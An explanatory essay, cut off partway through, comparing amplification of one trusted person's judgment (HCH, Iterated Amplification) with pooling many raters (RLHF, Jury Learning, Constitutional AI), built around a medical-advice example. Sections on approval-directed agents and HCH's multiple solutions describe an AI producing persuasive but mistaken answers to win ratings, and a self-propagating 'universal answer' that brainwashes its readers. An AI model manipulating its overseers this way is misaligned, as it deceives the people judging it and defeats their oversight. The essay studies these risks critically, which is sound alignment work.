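# Scaling up one trusted person's judgment or pooling many people's: which is safer for AI alignment?

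## What is being compared: two sources of human judgment and three kinds of error

AI alignment is the task of making artificial intelligence systems reliably do what people want. Almost every alignment method relies at some point on human judgment to decide which of a system's outputs are good, so its designers have to choose whose judgment to use. Some proposals multiply one trusted person's thinking with copies, imitations or AI assistants that answer as the person would. Researchers call this amplification, and a plainer name is scaling one person. Other proposals use pooling, which combines the judgments, principles or values of many people into one output by voting, averaging, deliberation or training on all of them. The two approaches remove different errors, so which one is safer depends a good deal on which errors people make.

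### Why AI training needs human judges

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it tends to reproduce whatever its training data contained, including harmful material. The dominant remedy is reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, people rank several of the model's outputs. Second, the developers combine the rankings where more than one person ranked the same output. Third, they use the result to build a reward model, a program that gives any possible output a score. Fourth, they adjust the original model until it tends to produce outputs with high scores. If the raters consistently make the same mistake in the first step, it ends up in the reward model and then in the finished system.

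Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, start from the premise that developers cannot replace raters with written rules, because human values are too detailed and too entangled with facts about the world. People often fail to state the rule behind an intuition but can still say whether one particular action is better than another. The practical approach is therefore to ask them about many particular cases and let a model generalise from their answers.

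Some work in mathematics and coding avoids this problem because a final answer or a suite of tests can settle whether an output is correct (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) says that such checks can't be used for the vast majority of real-world tasks. Medical advice is one of these tasks, and developers there often use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI grader applies to each answer. A rubric still relies on human judgment, but at an earlier stage, because somebody has to foresee what might go wrong. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took AI-written answers to medical questions, inserted a single clinically significant error into each, and scored both versions against the same rubric. The most common result was a tie on all three medical benchmarks they tried. In their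 opening illustration, a hundredfold dosing error makes no real difference to the score.

Human judges get less reliable as the work gets harder to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree, from fuzzy tasks, where nobody can fully specify what a good output is. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The trouble comes with fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, because training a model on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes they catch and leaves the ones they miss.

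In the experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced silently defective work. When they missed the defects, they were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some misread evidence of the defect.

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI work that people cannot efficiently judge. According to the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda (AISI's *Cognitive Science*), the usual hope is to reduce hard questions to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. Bowkis and colleagues object that existing schemes assume a single human can give a clear and correct verdict on each easier question, when experts may well disagree about those too.

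### One doctor or a panel

Suppose a patient with a heart condition asks an AI system whether she can add a new painkiller to the drugs she already takes. The system writes four pages on doses, interactions, warning signs and when to go to hospital. Is this answer safe to send?

One design gives the question to a single doctor whom colleagues trust. She has no time to check four pages properly, let alone thousands of such replies a day, so the developers build AI copies of her. One copy checks the doses, another checks the interactions, and a third checks whether the warning signs would get the patient to hospital in time. A fourth weighs their reports and gives the verdict she would have given. The idealised form of this design, in which copies can consult further copies, is called HCH ("humans consulting HCH"). The other design sends the four pages to many people, perhaps doctors and pharmacists,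 perhaps patients as well, and combines their ratings. The two designs can also be mixed, as in debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

Panels of this sort already exist. HealthBench, a dataset for testing medical AI, includes verdicts by 186 doctors on whether AI answers met particular criteria. It covers 29,511 cases, most judged by two doctors. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that the doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. On a fair share of cases, then, choosing a single doctor also determines the verdict. The amplified doctor remains mostly a proposal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

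### Shared, personal and occasion errors

*Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of one doctor to illustrate two ways in which judgment varies. The doctor once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer, and now refers every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. This is a personal error, because it persists from week to week and other doctors do not share it. Running late at the end of a clinic, the same doctor tells another patient with the same pain that he has strained a muscle. This is an occasion error, because the doctor might have given a different answer on a quieter afternoon.

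If every cardiologist in the country learned from the same mistaken guideline, they would make a shared error, and consulting more of them would only repeat it.

The division comes, with some relabelling, from the book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) summarises the book's formula for total error as the square of bias (the average error) plus the square of noise (the scatter around that average). It adds that the same psychological bias counts towards the bias term if most judges have it and towards the noise term if only some do. Whether an error is shared therefore depends on the group. If pharmacists who never read the cardiologists' guideline join the group, part of what looked like a shared error becomes a difference between people.

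Researchers have found all three kinds of error. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey in which surgeons judged the same situations twice; on 12 of the 19 test cases, at least a fifth of the answers reversed. Some shared errors come from the AI system itself. In a study that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the inexperienced. Adding more radiologists who saw the same suggestions would have done little to correct these errors.

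### The arithmetic of asking again and asking others

Suppose that judges rate the four pages for safety from 0 to 100, and that there is a true rating. Person i's answer on a given occasion is then

judgment = truth + b + s_i + e

where b is the shared error, s_i the personal error and e the occasion error. The personal errors average zero across the group, since b has already absorbed anything the group has in common, and their variance is σ_s². The occasion errors average zero over occasions, with variance σ_e². All of them are independent of one another.

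Pick one person at random, ask m times and average the answers. The average is off by b + s_i + ē, where ē is the mean of the m occasion errors. Squaring this gives b² + s_i² + ē² plus cross terms such as 2·b·s_i. Over all the people and occasions that chance might have picked, the cross terms average zero. The term s_i² averages σ_s², and ē² averages σ_e²/m, because the mean of m independent draws has one m-th of the variance of a single draw. So the expected squared error is

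b² + σ_s² + σ_e²/m

If n different people answer once each, their personal errors get averaged as well, and the result is

b² + (σ_s² + σ_e²)/n

With b = 2, σ_s = 3 and σ_e = 3, the numbers come out as follows.

| Who judges | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| One person, once | 4 + 9 + 9 = 22 |
| One person, 25 times | 4 + 9 + 0.36 = 13.36 |
| One person, without limit | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| Two people, once each | 4 + 18/2 = 13 |
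| 25 people, once each | 4 + 18/25 = 4.72 |
| Unlimited people, once each | 4 |

In this example, asking one person an unlimited number of times does exactly as well as asking two people once each, which is close to what happens in practice. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, applied the same three-part model to about 1.2 million guesses at the number of objects in a large container, from three prize competitions at Dutch casinos. After they removed learning effects, unlimited guesses from one person were worth about 1.5 guesses from different people, which implies that personal errors had roughly twice the variance of occasion errors. Long gaps between guesses raised the figure only to about two. They expect repetition to help even less in most real-world settings, where people differ in more ways than they do when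 guessing the number of objects in a container.

The casino data also show the error that remains after pooling many guesses. Across more than 400,000 entries in 2015, the typical guess (the geometric mean, which suits such lopsided data) was 86% too high. This error is b, and adding more players would not have changed it.

The formulas leave out two things. First, they include only the benefit of repeating the doctor's judgment, while advocates of amplification expect more from the copies. A copy with a free afternoon could look up the dose, for example, which might directly reduce b or s_i. Second, squared error understates the harm of stable mistakes once the ratings are used for training. Chance errors push the model in different directions over time, but if a rating is wrong in the same direction every time, the model can learn to produce whatever earns that rating.

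### The person who beats the crowd

The figure of 13 is for a person picked at random, but the trusted doctor would not be. Suppose her personal error partly offsets the shared one, so that her total stable error, b + s_i, is 1. The average of her m answers then has an expected squared error of 1 + 9/m. With three answers that is 4, which is lower than any finite crowd from the same population can reach, and with more answers it approaches 1.

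Such people need not be rare. If personal errors follow a bell curve, as van Dolder and van den Assem assume, about 21% of the people in this example have a total stable error no larger than 1 in either direction, and about 41% have one smaller than the crowd's 2. But it is hard to identify these people before trusting them, because someone's stable error can be measured only on questions with known answers, and the doctor's job is to judge the others. So this part of the dispute depends on whether a good record on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones.

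HealthBench gives some reason for doubt. Borgohain and Mariathas found that which doctor did the grading explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion explained another 15.8%, and neither explained the remaining 81.8%. The researchers connect this to an old finding about clinical reasoning, that a physician's performance on one case does not predict performance on the next. The evidence is indirect, though, because the 2.4% measures differences in doctors' general strictness, not accuracy. And since no doctor graded the same case twice, the remainder mixes doctors' stable quirks about particular cases with occasion error. Also, anyone who can pick out one doctor to trust can presumably pick out twenty, so the fair comparison is between that doctor and a chosen panel.

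### When there is no agreed right answer

All of this assumes that there is a correct answer. That assumption holds for some of the four pages. Whether the stated dose is correct, for example, is a factual question, so the error formulas apply. On such questions, Coyne would have developers treat raters as sources of evidence and choose them for their expertise.

Other parts of the advice depend on values as well as facts. One example is whether the system should send a patient with a probable tension headache to the emergency department in case it is a stroke. The chance of a stroke is a matter of fact, but the decision also depends on how many unnecessary trips are worth one stroke caught in time. That is a question of value, and two doctors with identical medical knowledge can answer it differently. When Farrow and colleagues had clinicians review the errors they had inserted, there was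 strong agreement that dosage errors could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The reviewers' disagreement was concentrated in four types of error, including needlessly urgent referral.

Some disagreements that look like clashes of values may arise because two doctors fill in a missing fact differently. In HealthBench, doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the patient's question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty.

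One way to define "error" on a pure value question, which Irving and Askell consider, is as distance from reflective equilibrium, the verdict a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and their biases pointed out to them. By that definition, a tired doctor can be mistaken about her own values. But each person has a separate target, and Irving and Askell expect disagreements to persist even after ideal reflection, so the term s_i combines mistakes with real differences in values. Pooling shrinks both, so a fall in σ_s²/n may partly reflect the loss of a minority's values. Amplifying one doctor's judgment leaves both in place and applies her tolerance for risk to every patient.

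Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, Coyne's alternative is to stop looking for a correct answer. Raters may instead have authority as a representative sample of the public, whose decision counts because of who they are. Or they may extend the designers' own preferences, which Coyne thinks is acceptable for something like tone of voice. Questions about community standards fall between these and questions with a correct answer. Whether most people find a phrase offensive is a fact about those people, and the spread of their answers is part of what the developers want to measure.

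Irving and Askell wrote mainly about aligning AI to one individual. They set the group case aside because the problem is "already hard for a single person", but said the group case still mattered. When people disagree, they suggest that an AI system look for an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or hold off while people deliberate further. They concede that a driver whose brakes have failed cannot hold off. The patient with the headache can't either, because waiting is one of the two options in dispute.

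## The case for scaling up one trusted person

An AI system that is accountable to a single doctor does not have to wait for other doctors to agree about a patient's headache. Amplification is meant to give her enough time to judge every reply herself.

### A doctor who can consult copies of herself

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described HCH in January 2016 and later republished the description as *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). He imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would with the machine's help. When Hugh asks it a question, he therefore gets the answer of a copy of himself, who could consult another copy, and so on.

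Put the doctor in Hugh's place, and let D(Q, M) be the answer she gives to question Q when she can consult machine M. HCH is then a machine M that satisfies

M(Q) = D(Q, M) for every question Q.

The equation contains nothing about truth or good results. It ties the machine's answers to what one person would say with the machine's help.

Suppose the patient already takes ramipril, which lowers blood pressure, and furosemide, which makes the kidneys pass more water. The AI system's four-page reply tells her she can add ibuprofen, and the doctor at the top of the tree has to decide whether the reply is safe to send. The doctor asks the machine separate questions about the doses, the interactions and the warning signs, and each question goes to a different copy. The copies asked about doses and warning signs answer straight away. The copy asked about interactions splits the question again, asking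 three more copies to look up ibuprofen with ramipril, ibuprofen with furosemide, and all three drugs together.

Two of the bottom copies then report that their pair of drugs calls for caution, and the third reports that the three drugs together can cause sudden kidney damage. The copy above them condenses their answers into one sentence, saying that the reply allows a combination the patient should avoid, and the doctor at the top decides not to send it. Each of the seven doctors in the tree did only a small piece of the work. The result depended on one copy thinking to ask about all three drugs at once, and only experiments can show how reliably people divide questions well.

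Such a chain may never end. Richard Kennaway pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post that if Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, his copy must do the same. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that passing a question on unchanged creates an infinite series of copies that never do any work. The process does finish if Hugh answers whatever he can and splits up only what he can't. Copies can also pass down a record of how far they have subdivided the question, or report back that they made no progress.

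Vaniver's example is a mathematical conjecture that Hugh can't prove but could with three lemmas (smaller results that a proof relies on), so he asks a separate copy of himself to prove each one. The copy working on the first lemma needs three more, and the copy below that one finds a proof. Because copies communicate only up and down the tree, they might prove the same useful lemma thousands of times in different branches.

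### How much a large tree might achieve

The commenter cousin_it asked Christiano for the hardest problem he could imagine being solved by a tree with ten levels, in which each copy of the person gets ten queries and one day to think. Christiano guessed that it was in the ballpark of going "from no calculus to general relativity", provided that the copies can use pointers, which are references that let one copy hand another a long piece of work without rewriting it. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

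A tree of that size contains 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ copies, or about 1.1 billion. Together they do about three million years of work, though no copy works for more than a day. Nine-tenths of them are at the bottom level and have nobody to consult.

In reply, cousin_it said that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. If that is right, no single copy ever understands the physics, and the understanding has to lie in how the copies' notes fit together. Some long tasks can clearly be split among copies. To compare 300 drug trials, the doctor could give each trial to one copy and have others combine the summaries. Learning a new branch of mathematics may not split the same way, because a student needs to keep the early chapters in mind to understand the later ones. HCH's advocates hope that a large enough tree of people thinking briefly can match one person thinking for a very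 long time. Much of the disagreement about HCH's power is about how many tasks can be split like the drug trials.

The doctor's copies can find facts that she would have missed on every attempt, because they answer different questions, whereas the casino players answered the same question repeatedly.

### Training a model to stand in for the tree

Nobody can build a tree from a billion copies of one doctor, so a practical scheme has to approximate it. The main proposal is Iterated Amplification, from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). For tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate directly, it builds the training signal from solutions to easier subproblems.

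The version that follows HCH most closely works in rounds:

1. The developers train a model, M₀, to imitate the answers that the doctor gives without help.
2. They give her copies of M₀ as assistants. She splits up harder questions, hands the parts to the assistants and combines what comes back. This is the amplification step.
3. They train a new model, M₁, to produce directly the answers that she reached with assistance. This step is called distillation.
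4. They give her copies of M₁ as assistants and repeat.

In the earlier notation, M₀(Q) approximates D(Q, nobody), and each later model Mₙ₊₁(Q) approximates D(Q, Mₙ). Suppose that the imitations are perfect and that the doctor always asks three questions. M₀ then matches the work of one doctor, M₁ matches that of 1 + 3 = 4, M₂ that of 13 and M₃ that of 40. If she asks ten questions each time, M₉ gives the answers of the whole ten-level tree. Each example in the final round of training takes only one session with the doctor and ten calls to M₈, which already gives the answers of the nine levels below. But each round needs its own training run, so no developer can reach the endless tree of the definition.

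Real imitations are imperfect, and a mistake in M₀ comes back to the doctor in the next round as an assistant's advice. The approach depends heavily on what happens to such mistakes over many rounds.

Christiano and colleagues compare their method to Expert Iteration, a technique from game-playing AI in which a slow search improves on a fast network's moves and the network then learns to imitate the search. A game's rules determine who won, but Iterated Amplification has no such external reward, so if the doctor and her assistants agree on something false, nothing in the training process would correct them. In experiments, the method efficiently learned complex behaviour in algorithmic environments. This is evidence that the training loop works on problems with a clean structure, but it doesn't show how well the loop preserves a person's judgment about medicine or values.

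### Imitating the doctor or pleasing her

*Humans Consulting HCH* defines several versions that a developer could build. In HCHᴾ, a prediction algorithm P predicts what the person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. In max-HCHᴬ, a reinforcement learning algorithm A searches for the output the person would rate highest after consulting max-HCHᴬ. A third version replaces the predictor with a market whose participants bet on what the person will say.

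Christiano warns that HCHᴾ is totally different from P's prediction of HCH. To predict HCH, the algorithm P would have to work out what an endless tree of perfect copies would conclude. In HCHᴾ, P only has to predict the next answer of one doctor whose assistants are P's own fallible predictions. He expects HCHᴾ to give worse predictions but thinks it is easier to implement.

The difference between imitation and approval has larger consequences. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes Christiano's description of an approval-directed agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the medical case, an imitating model writes the reply the doctor would have written. An approval-seeking model searches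 for the reply she would rate highest, which might be a clearer explanation than she could have written or a mistaken one that she would find very persuasive.

Supporters of imitation argue that the result of perfect training is easier to reason about with imitation than with approval. A perfectly trained imitator would behave like a tree of people, and researchers can reason about what those people would read, write and pass on. With approval, every link between two people in the tree contains a system that is trying to win a high rating. People already game one another's approval often, and nobody knows what the best possible attempt to win a high rating would look like.

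One proposed fix is for the doctor to write her own answer first, then score the model's answer by how close it is to hers. Her approval would then measure how well the model imitates her. But she still sees the model's answer before scoring it, and a persuasive answer could change her idea of what counts as close.

Imitation limits what a system can do. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably match the full capability of the underlying algorithm and that HCHᴾ probably could not. An imitator works the way a person would, and some problems may be solvable only by a search that no person would carry out. If the doctor's copies set up such a search themselves and pick whichever result they find most convincing, the imitation has the same weakness as approval. The safety argument for imitation is therefore strongest on problems that people can solve by dividing them up, without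 any search for what pleases the judge.

### Why a single source might be safer

Scaling up one person's judgment, as HCH does, requires no rule for combining many people's views. The best-known proposal for extrapolating a whole group's values is coherent extrapolated volition, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. An AI system would work out what humanity would want with much greater intelligence, knowledge and time to reflect. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, an essay on founding principles for artificial superintelligence, objects that this assumes people's values would converge and some mechanism could reduce the opinions of multitudes to a single "we". The essay also calls the proposal notably ambiguous about how anyone would implement it.

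The doctor has conflicting values of her own. She wants her patients to live long and also to make their own choices. But she has to settle such conflicts whenever she treats anyone, and a model that imitates her copies the way she settles them. Relying on one person's judgment also doesn't have to mean serving only that person's interests. She can ask a copy of herself what a particular patient cares about, and if she believes that she should do what her patients want, a faithful imitation will act on that belief. The advantage is still limited, because other people will still disagree with her and she decides how much their disagreements count.

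A second attraction is precision. Christiano thought that HCH was "easy to specify very precisely" and was the best available way to define what he called a human's enlightened judgment, though he added that it had plenty of problems. Given a particular doctor, a set time for each answer and a fixed number of levels, HCH refers to something definite, even if nobody can compute it, whereas people can disagree about what a phrase like "what humanity would want" refers to.

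Developers can also study one person closely before they copy her. They can test her on difficult cases, watch how she divides questions, train her to correct her mistakes, or choose somebody else. All the copies then start with the same training and use words the same way. The definition doesn't solve the separate problem of how developers should choose her and who might influence the choice.

Finally, if the doctor is cautious, she can decide never to run a program she doesn't understand, and never to search through all possible arguments for the one that persuades her most. Her copies make the same decision, so the refusal holds at every level of the tree.

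Christiano acknowledged that the more guarded the human is, the less capable the system becomes, though it also becomes more likely to reflect that person's interests. At the extreme, if a doctor agrees to answer only simple sums, the resulting tree is perfectly safe but useless. Saying that HCH is safe therefore means little without also saying what the tree can still do. Faithful copying can also work against the system's users, because a tree that reflects the doctor accurately will withhold information or mislead them wherever she would decide to do so after that much thought.

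Christiano hoped that, in the best case, the practical versions would be as capable as the algorithms they are built from and would stay aligned with the human's enlightened judgment, at least when the human is "suitably prudent and wise". He did not know whether to expect either outcome. He also suggested using HCH itself as the standard for deciding whether a system matches that judgment. A reckless person's system could meet that standard perfectly, because the tree that judges it consists of copies of the same reckless person. The safety argument depends heavily on the person being prudent and wise, and the definition of HCH provides no way to check this.

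### The 2012 version: one mind with unlimited time

Christiano tried to define a goal for an AI system through one person's reflection four years before he described HCH. Bostrom calls this general strategy indirect normativity. The designer specifies an AI system's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned this into a precise specification. He claimed that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without caveats. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

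In this construction, the developers collect very detailed data about one real person's brain and define a virtual human as the simplest mathematical system that would match the data. They then define a hypothetical world in which this virtual human has enormous computing power and can copy himself. After reflecting as much as he likes, he reports a verdict, and the AI system's goal is to do well according to that verdict.

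The system only has to reason about what the result would probably be, as a person can, without running any of this. If people can tell that the virtual human would condemn torture, a system that reasons as well as they do should conclude the same and avoid it.

One critic in an online thread about *Formalizing value extrapolation* doubted this last step. Suppose the developers replaced the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the data but from which nobody can feasibly recover it. People would still expect the virtual human to condemn torture, but the AI system could not work that out from the formal definition alone. So the argument relies on the system having other evidence about what the definition refers to, which Christiano suggested it might get by watching people or asking them.

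The virtual human starts out alone and with sole authority, but may decide to share that authority with many others. In the same thread, Christiano said that one of the first things a person in that position would probably do is make the surroundings extremely pleasant. Another would be to create a community to work with, by copying himself, emulating other people, or simulating whole worlds like Earth.

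Several participants thought that this asked too much of anyone. One argued that it was far too hard for a single person to create people who do not yet exist in the simulation, organise them productively and stop everyone's values from drifting over such a long period. Another imagined a prisoner who has to spend a lifetime on one moral question and gives the wrong answer out of spite. Somebody else feared endless procrastination, since unlimited computing power can supply unlimited entertainment. Christiano conceded that values might change. In his example, a person who finds an infinitely powerful computer in the room will realise that the situation is hypothetical, and may come to care more about hypothetical people.

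HCH avoids some of this because each copy works for only a limited time, so nobody spends a thousand years alone with a computer. But the time limit makes HCH rely much more heavily on dividing problems into short pieces.

*Indirect decision theory*, a post on Christiano's AI control blog, describes another way to ask less of the reflecting person. He first defines the value of a whole possible world:

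U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

To judge an entire world, he notes, he might have to think for so long that he became a very different person. So he considers judging actions instead:

U′(a) = how good I would judge action a to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

In the medical case, the doctor now only has to judge whether to send the four pages, instead of rating every future that might follow from them. She still needs to understand the consequences, but Christiano argues that her reflection only has to be as wise as the AI system it guides. A benefit of sending the pages that she could never foresee affects the system's choice only if the system can predict that she would like the result. He thinks this is a much lower bar than people would set for a process of reflection that they entrusted with the entire future.

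### A definition with several solutions

The equation for HCH can have more than one solution. Suppose the doctor isn't sure whether a guideline is sound, so she asks the machine and repeats its answer. For this question, the condition M(Q) = D(Q, M) reduces to M(Q) = M(Q), which holds whether the machine answers yes or no.

In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it raised a more alarming case. The machine might return a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same text as a reply. Every copy would pass it on, and the machine would still satisfy the definition. This leaves open whether a practical approximation would arrive at the right solution or at one like this.

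Christiano accepted the objection. If the questions are not well-founded, meaning that some chains of questions never end, choosing the human does not settle what HCH is. He added that if a bad solution exists, somebody has to rule it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer".

Limiting the depth of the tree removes the ambiguity. Each copy consults only copies one level down, and those at the bottom have no machine to consult, so their answers depend only on the unaided doctor. These answers determine the answers one level up, and so on to the top. Apart from chance variation in how the doctor answers, a ten-level tree therefore has exactly one solution. Training in rounds has the same structure, as long as the developers finish each model before they use it as an assistant for the next. A single model that keeps learning while it serves as its own assistant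 lacks this protection and could settle on any answers that support one another.

Even a unique solution may be bad. A copy near the bottom could stumble on a false but persuasive argument, and the copies above could believe it and pass it up. A depth limit stops the universal answer from existing merely because it supports itself, but somebody still has to make sure that no copy ever writes such an answer.

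### When the person follows a team's manual

Much of HCH's appeal comes from imagining a sensible person answering questions in ordinary language. Some alignment researchers doubt that this is enough to keep a large tree of copies safe. A well-meaning contractor who thinks about each question for a few minutes could hand control to an unsafe computer program without noticing. Designers may also keep messages between copies very short, because a long one could contain a manipulative argument that spreads from copy to copy. But a person who sees only a few lines at a time cannot exercise much wisdom.

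An alternative is to train the operator. A safety team writes a manual on how to divide questions safely, tests it on people like the operator, and monitors how well the operator applies it. In principle the team could replace the operator with a table of, say, 100 million possible questions, with instructions for splitting each one and combining the answers. The operator is useful because the full table would be too long to write. Similarly, nobody could list every ten-word English sentence with its German equivalent, but a trained person can translate any of them.

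The judgment in this version belongs mostly to the team. Trust in the tree depends more on the team's knowledge, its experiments and whatever it can prove about its rules than on the operator's good character. Part of HCH's appeal was the hope that people reasoning in their ordinary way would cope with problems nobody had foreseen, but a manual again relies on researchers to foresee them. Defenders reply that an operator can still notice a misprint in a question and answer it sensibly, and that the team can add a thousand sanity checks that a person working from intuition would never bother with. However, an operator who sees only very short messages has less chance to notice anything wrong.

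A manual also weakens the claim that scaling one person avoids merging values. If the ten members of a safety team disagree about needlessly urgent hospital referrals, they have to settle on one instruction before the operator starts work, perhaps by voting, bargaining or letting the most senior member decide. Each method combines several people's judgments, and the tree then applies the result to every patient. But outsiders can read a written instruction and object to it, which is harder when the rule exists only in one doctor's intuition.

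## The case for pooling many people

When the ten members of a safety team vote on a manual, they are already pooling their judgments. Advocates of pooling would prefer to do this openly and with far more people, including some whom the result will affect.

### Why many people might be safer than one

Pooling answers from different people partly cancels their personal errors, but asking one person repeatedly doesn't. The jury theorem, a classic result about majority votes, shows a similar benefit for yes-or-no questions if the voters are independent and each is right more often than not. Developers who pool also don't need to find someone with exceptional judgment. They give up the chance of choosing a person who judges better than the group, but they avoid the risk of choosing one who judges much worse.

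A panel can also know things that most of its members don't. If the doctor would never have thought to ask about the patient's three drugs together, none of her copies would have either. On a panel of 25, one pharmacist who knows the answer may be enough, provided the others can use what she knows. Averaging the panel's ratings makes poor use of her knowledge. If 24 members rate the reply 90 out of 100 for safety and the pharmacist rates it 10, the average is 86.8 and the patient gets the dangerous advice. If the others had read her reason, most would presumably have changed their ratings. Pooling protects best against one person's blind spots when people exchange reasons, but many pooling methods collect only votes.

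Other arguments concern who has a say. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, argue that the people a system harms are well placed to recognise the harm. They also draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who thinks designers should look for principles that are widely considered fair rather than try to program in the true moral theory. On this view, the procedure itself matters, since people may accept the principles a fair process produces even if they dislike some of them.

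Pooling may also make a system harder to take over. Whoever picks, threatens or persuades the trusted doctor controls every copy of her, while someone who wants to swing a vote of a thousand people may have to win over hundreds. But pooling doesn't make it harder to control the people who write the questions, recruit the voters and turn their answers into a training signal.

### One reward model for many raters

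The most common kind of pooling happens in ordinary RLHF, where it is easy to overlook. Even if only one person judges each pair of answers, training the reward model pools these judgments by fitting a single set of scores to everyone's comparisons as closely as possible.

Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model for this, according to Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*. It links the scores of two answers, r_A and r_B, to the chance that a rater prefers A:

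P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Rearranging gives r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)). Suppose answer A tells the patient with the headache to see a family doctor this week, and answer B says to go to the emergency department. The gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, if 60% of raters prefer A, and about 2.2 if 90% do.

The scores therefore show how lopsided the vote was, but not who was in the minority or why. The developers train the system towards high scores, and the more they optimize for those scores, the more often it gives answer A. A 60–40 split among raters can turn into nearly the same advice for every patient. This is what the developers want if the 40% misread the patient's symptoms, but if those raters think that catching one stroke in time is worth more wasted trips, their view disappears from the output.

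Bao and colleagues describe the result as a sanitised consensus that erases minority viewpoints. They add that developers often filter out examples that raters disagreed on, which teaches a model to imitate agreement that doesn't exist. They also object to using a single number, because a high score for helpfulness can hide a serious safety violation.

### Choosing the jury

An alternative is to model each rater separately and pool their judgments only after training. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new example. A developer then specifies a jury, usually of twelve, by naming individuals or setting quotas, such as six women and six men. The program draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each one and returns the verdict of the median jury. The developer can therefore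 change the mix of raters without collecting new ratings.

Suppose jurors rate the urgency of the answer that sends the headache patient to the emergency department, on a scale from 0 (reasonable) to 4 (extremely excessive), and the developers reject the answer if the average is above 1. The model predicts a rating of 2 from emergency doctors, who see the crowded waiting rooms, and 0.4 from patients, who worry more about a missed stroke.

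| Emergency doctors | Patients | Average rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | (12 + 2.4)/12 = 1.20 | Reject |
| 5 | 7 | (10 + 2.8)/12 = 1.07 | Reject |
| 4 | 8 | (8 + 3.2)/12 = 0.93 | Accept |

No one's opinion changes between the rows, but giving two of the doctors' seats to patients reverses the verdict. Gordon and colleagues include a search for the smallest such change, so that developers can see when a decision depends on a couple of seats.

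They tested the method on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. On a scale of 0 to 4, a standard model that predicts one rating for everybody was off from individuals' ratings by an average of 0.90, and the jury model by 0.61. A version that used only people's demographic groups was off by 0.81, so much of the improvement came from learning how individuals differ from their group. The standard model's accuracy also varied more between groups. Its average error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for the jury model.

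Moderators of online communities then designed their own juries. On these juries, the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times their share among the dataset's raters, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times theirs. The moderators' juries changed 14% of the classifications compared with a standard classifier, but some of those changes may come from better predictions rather than different jurors.

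The real people behind the jury never see the new comment, because a model predicts their judgments. If the model misjudges most of them in the same way, changing the jury's makeup won't help. Somebody also has to choose that makeup. In a scenario from Gordon and colleagues, the founder of a news-sharing site designs a jury herself, then brings in members to test alternatives and agree on one. Without the members' involvement, the method would still make it clear whose judgment counts, but one person would make that choice.

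### How written principles become training signals

Developers can also pool people's judgments earlier, when they write the principles for judging which answers are better. Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, turns such principles into training data in two phases. First, the model drafts an answer, criticises it in light of a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Then the model produces pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The developers train a reward model on these choices, as they do on human comparisons in RLHF.

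People's judgment about harm thus enters mainly through the constitution's text, which an AI system applies to many cases. Developers can also give the finished model a constitution as instructions. But Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Anthropic's current constitution, thinks the more important use is to create and grade training data (Carlsmith 2026, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*). He was speaking only for himself.

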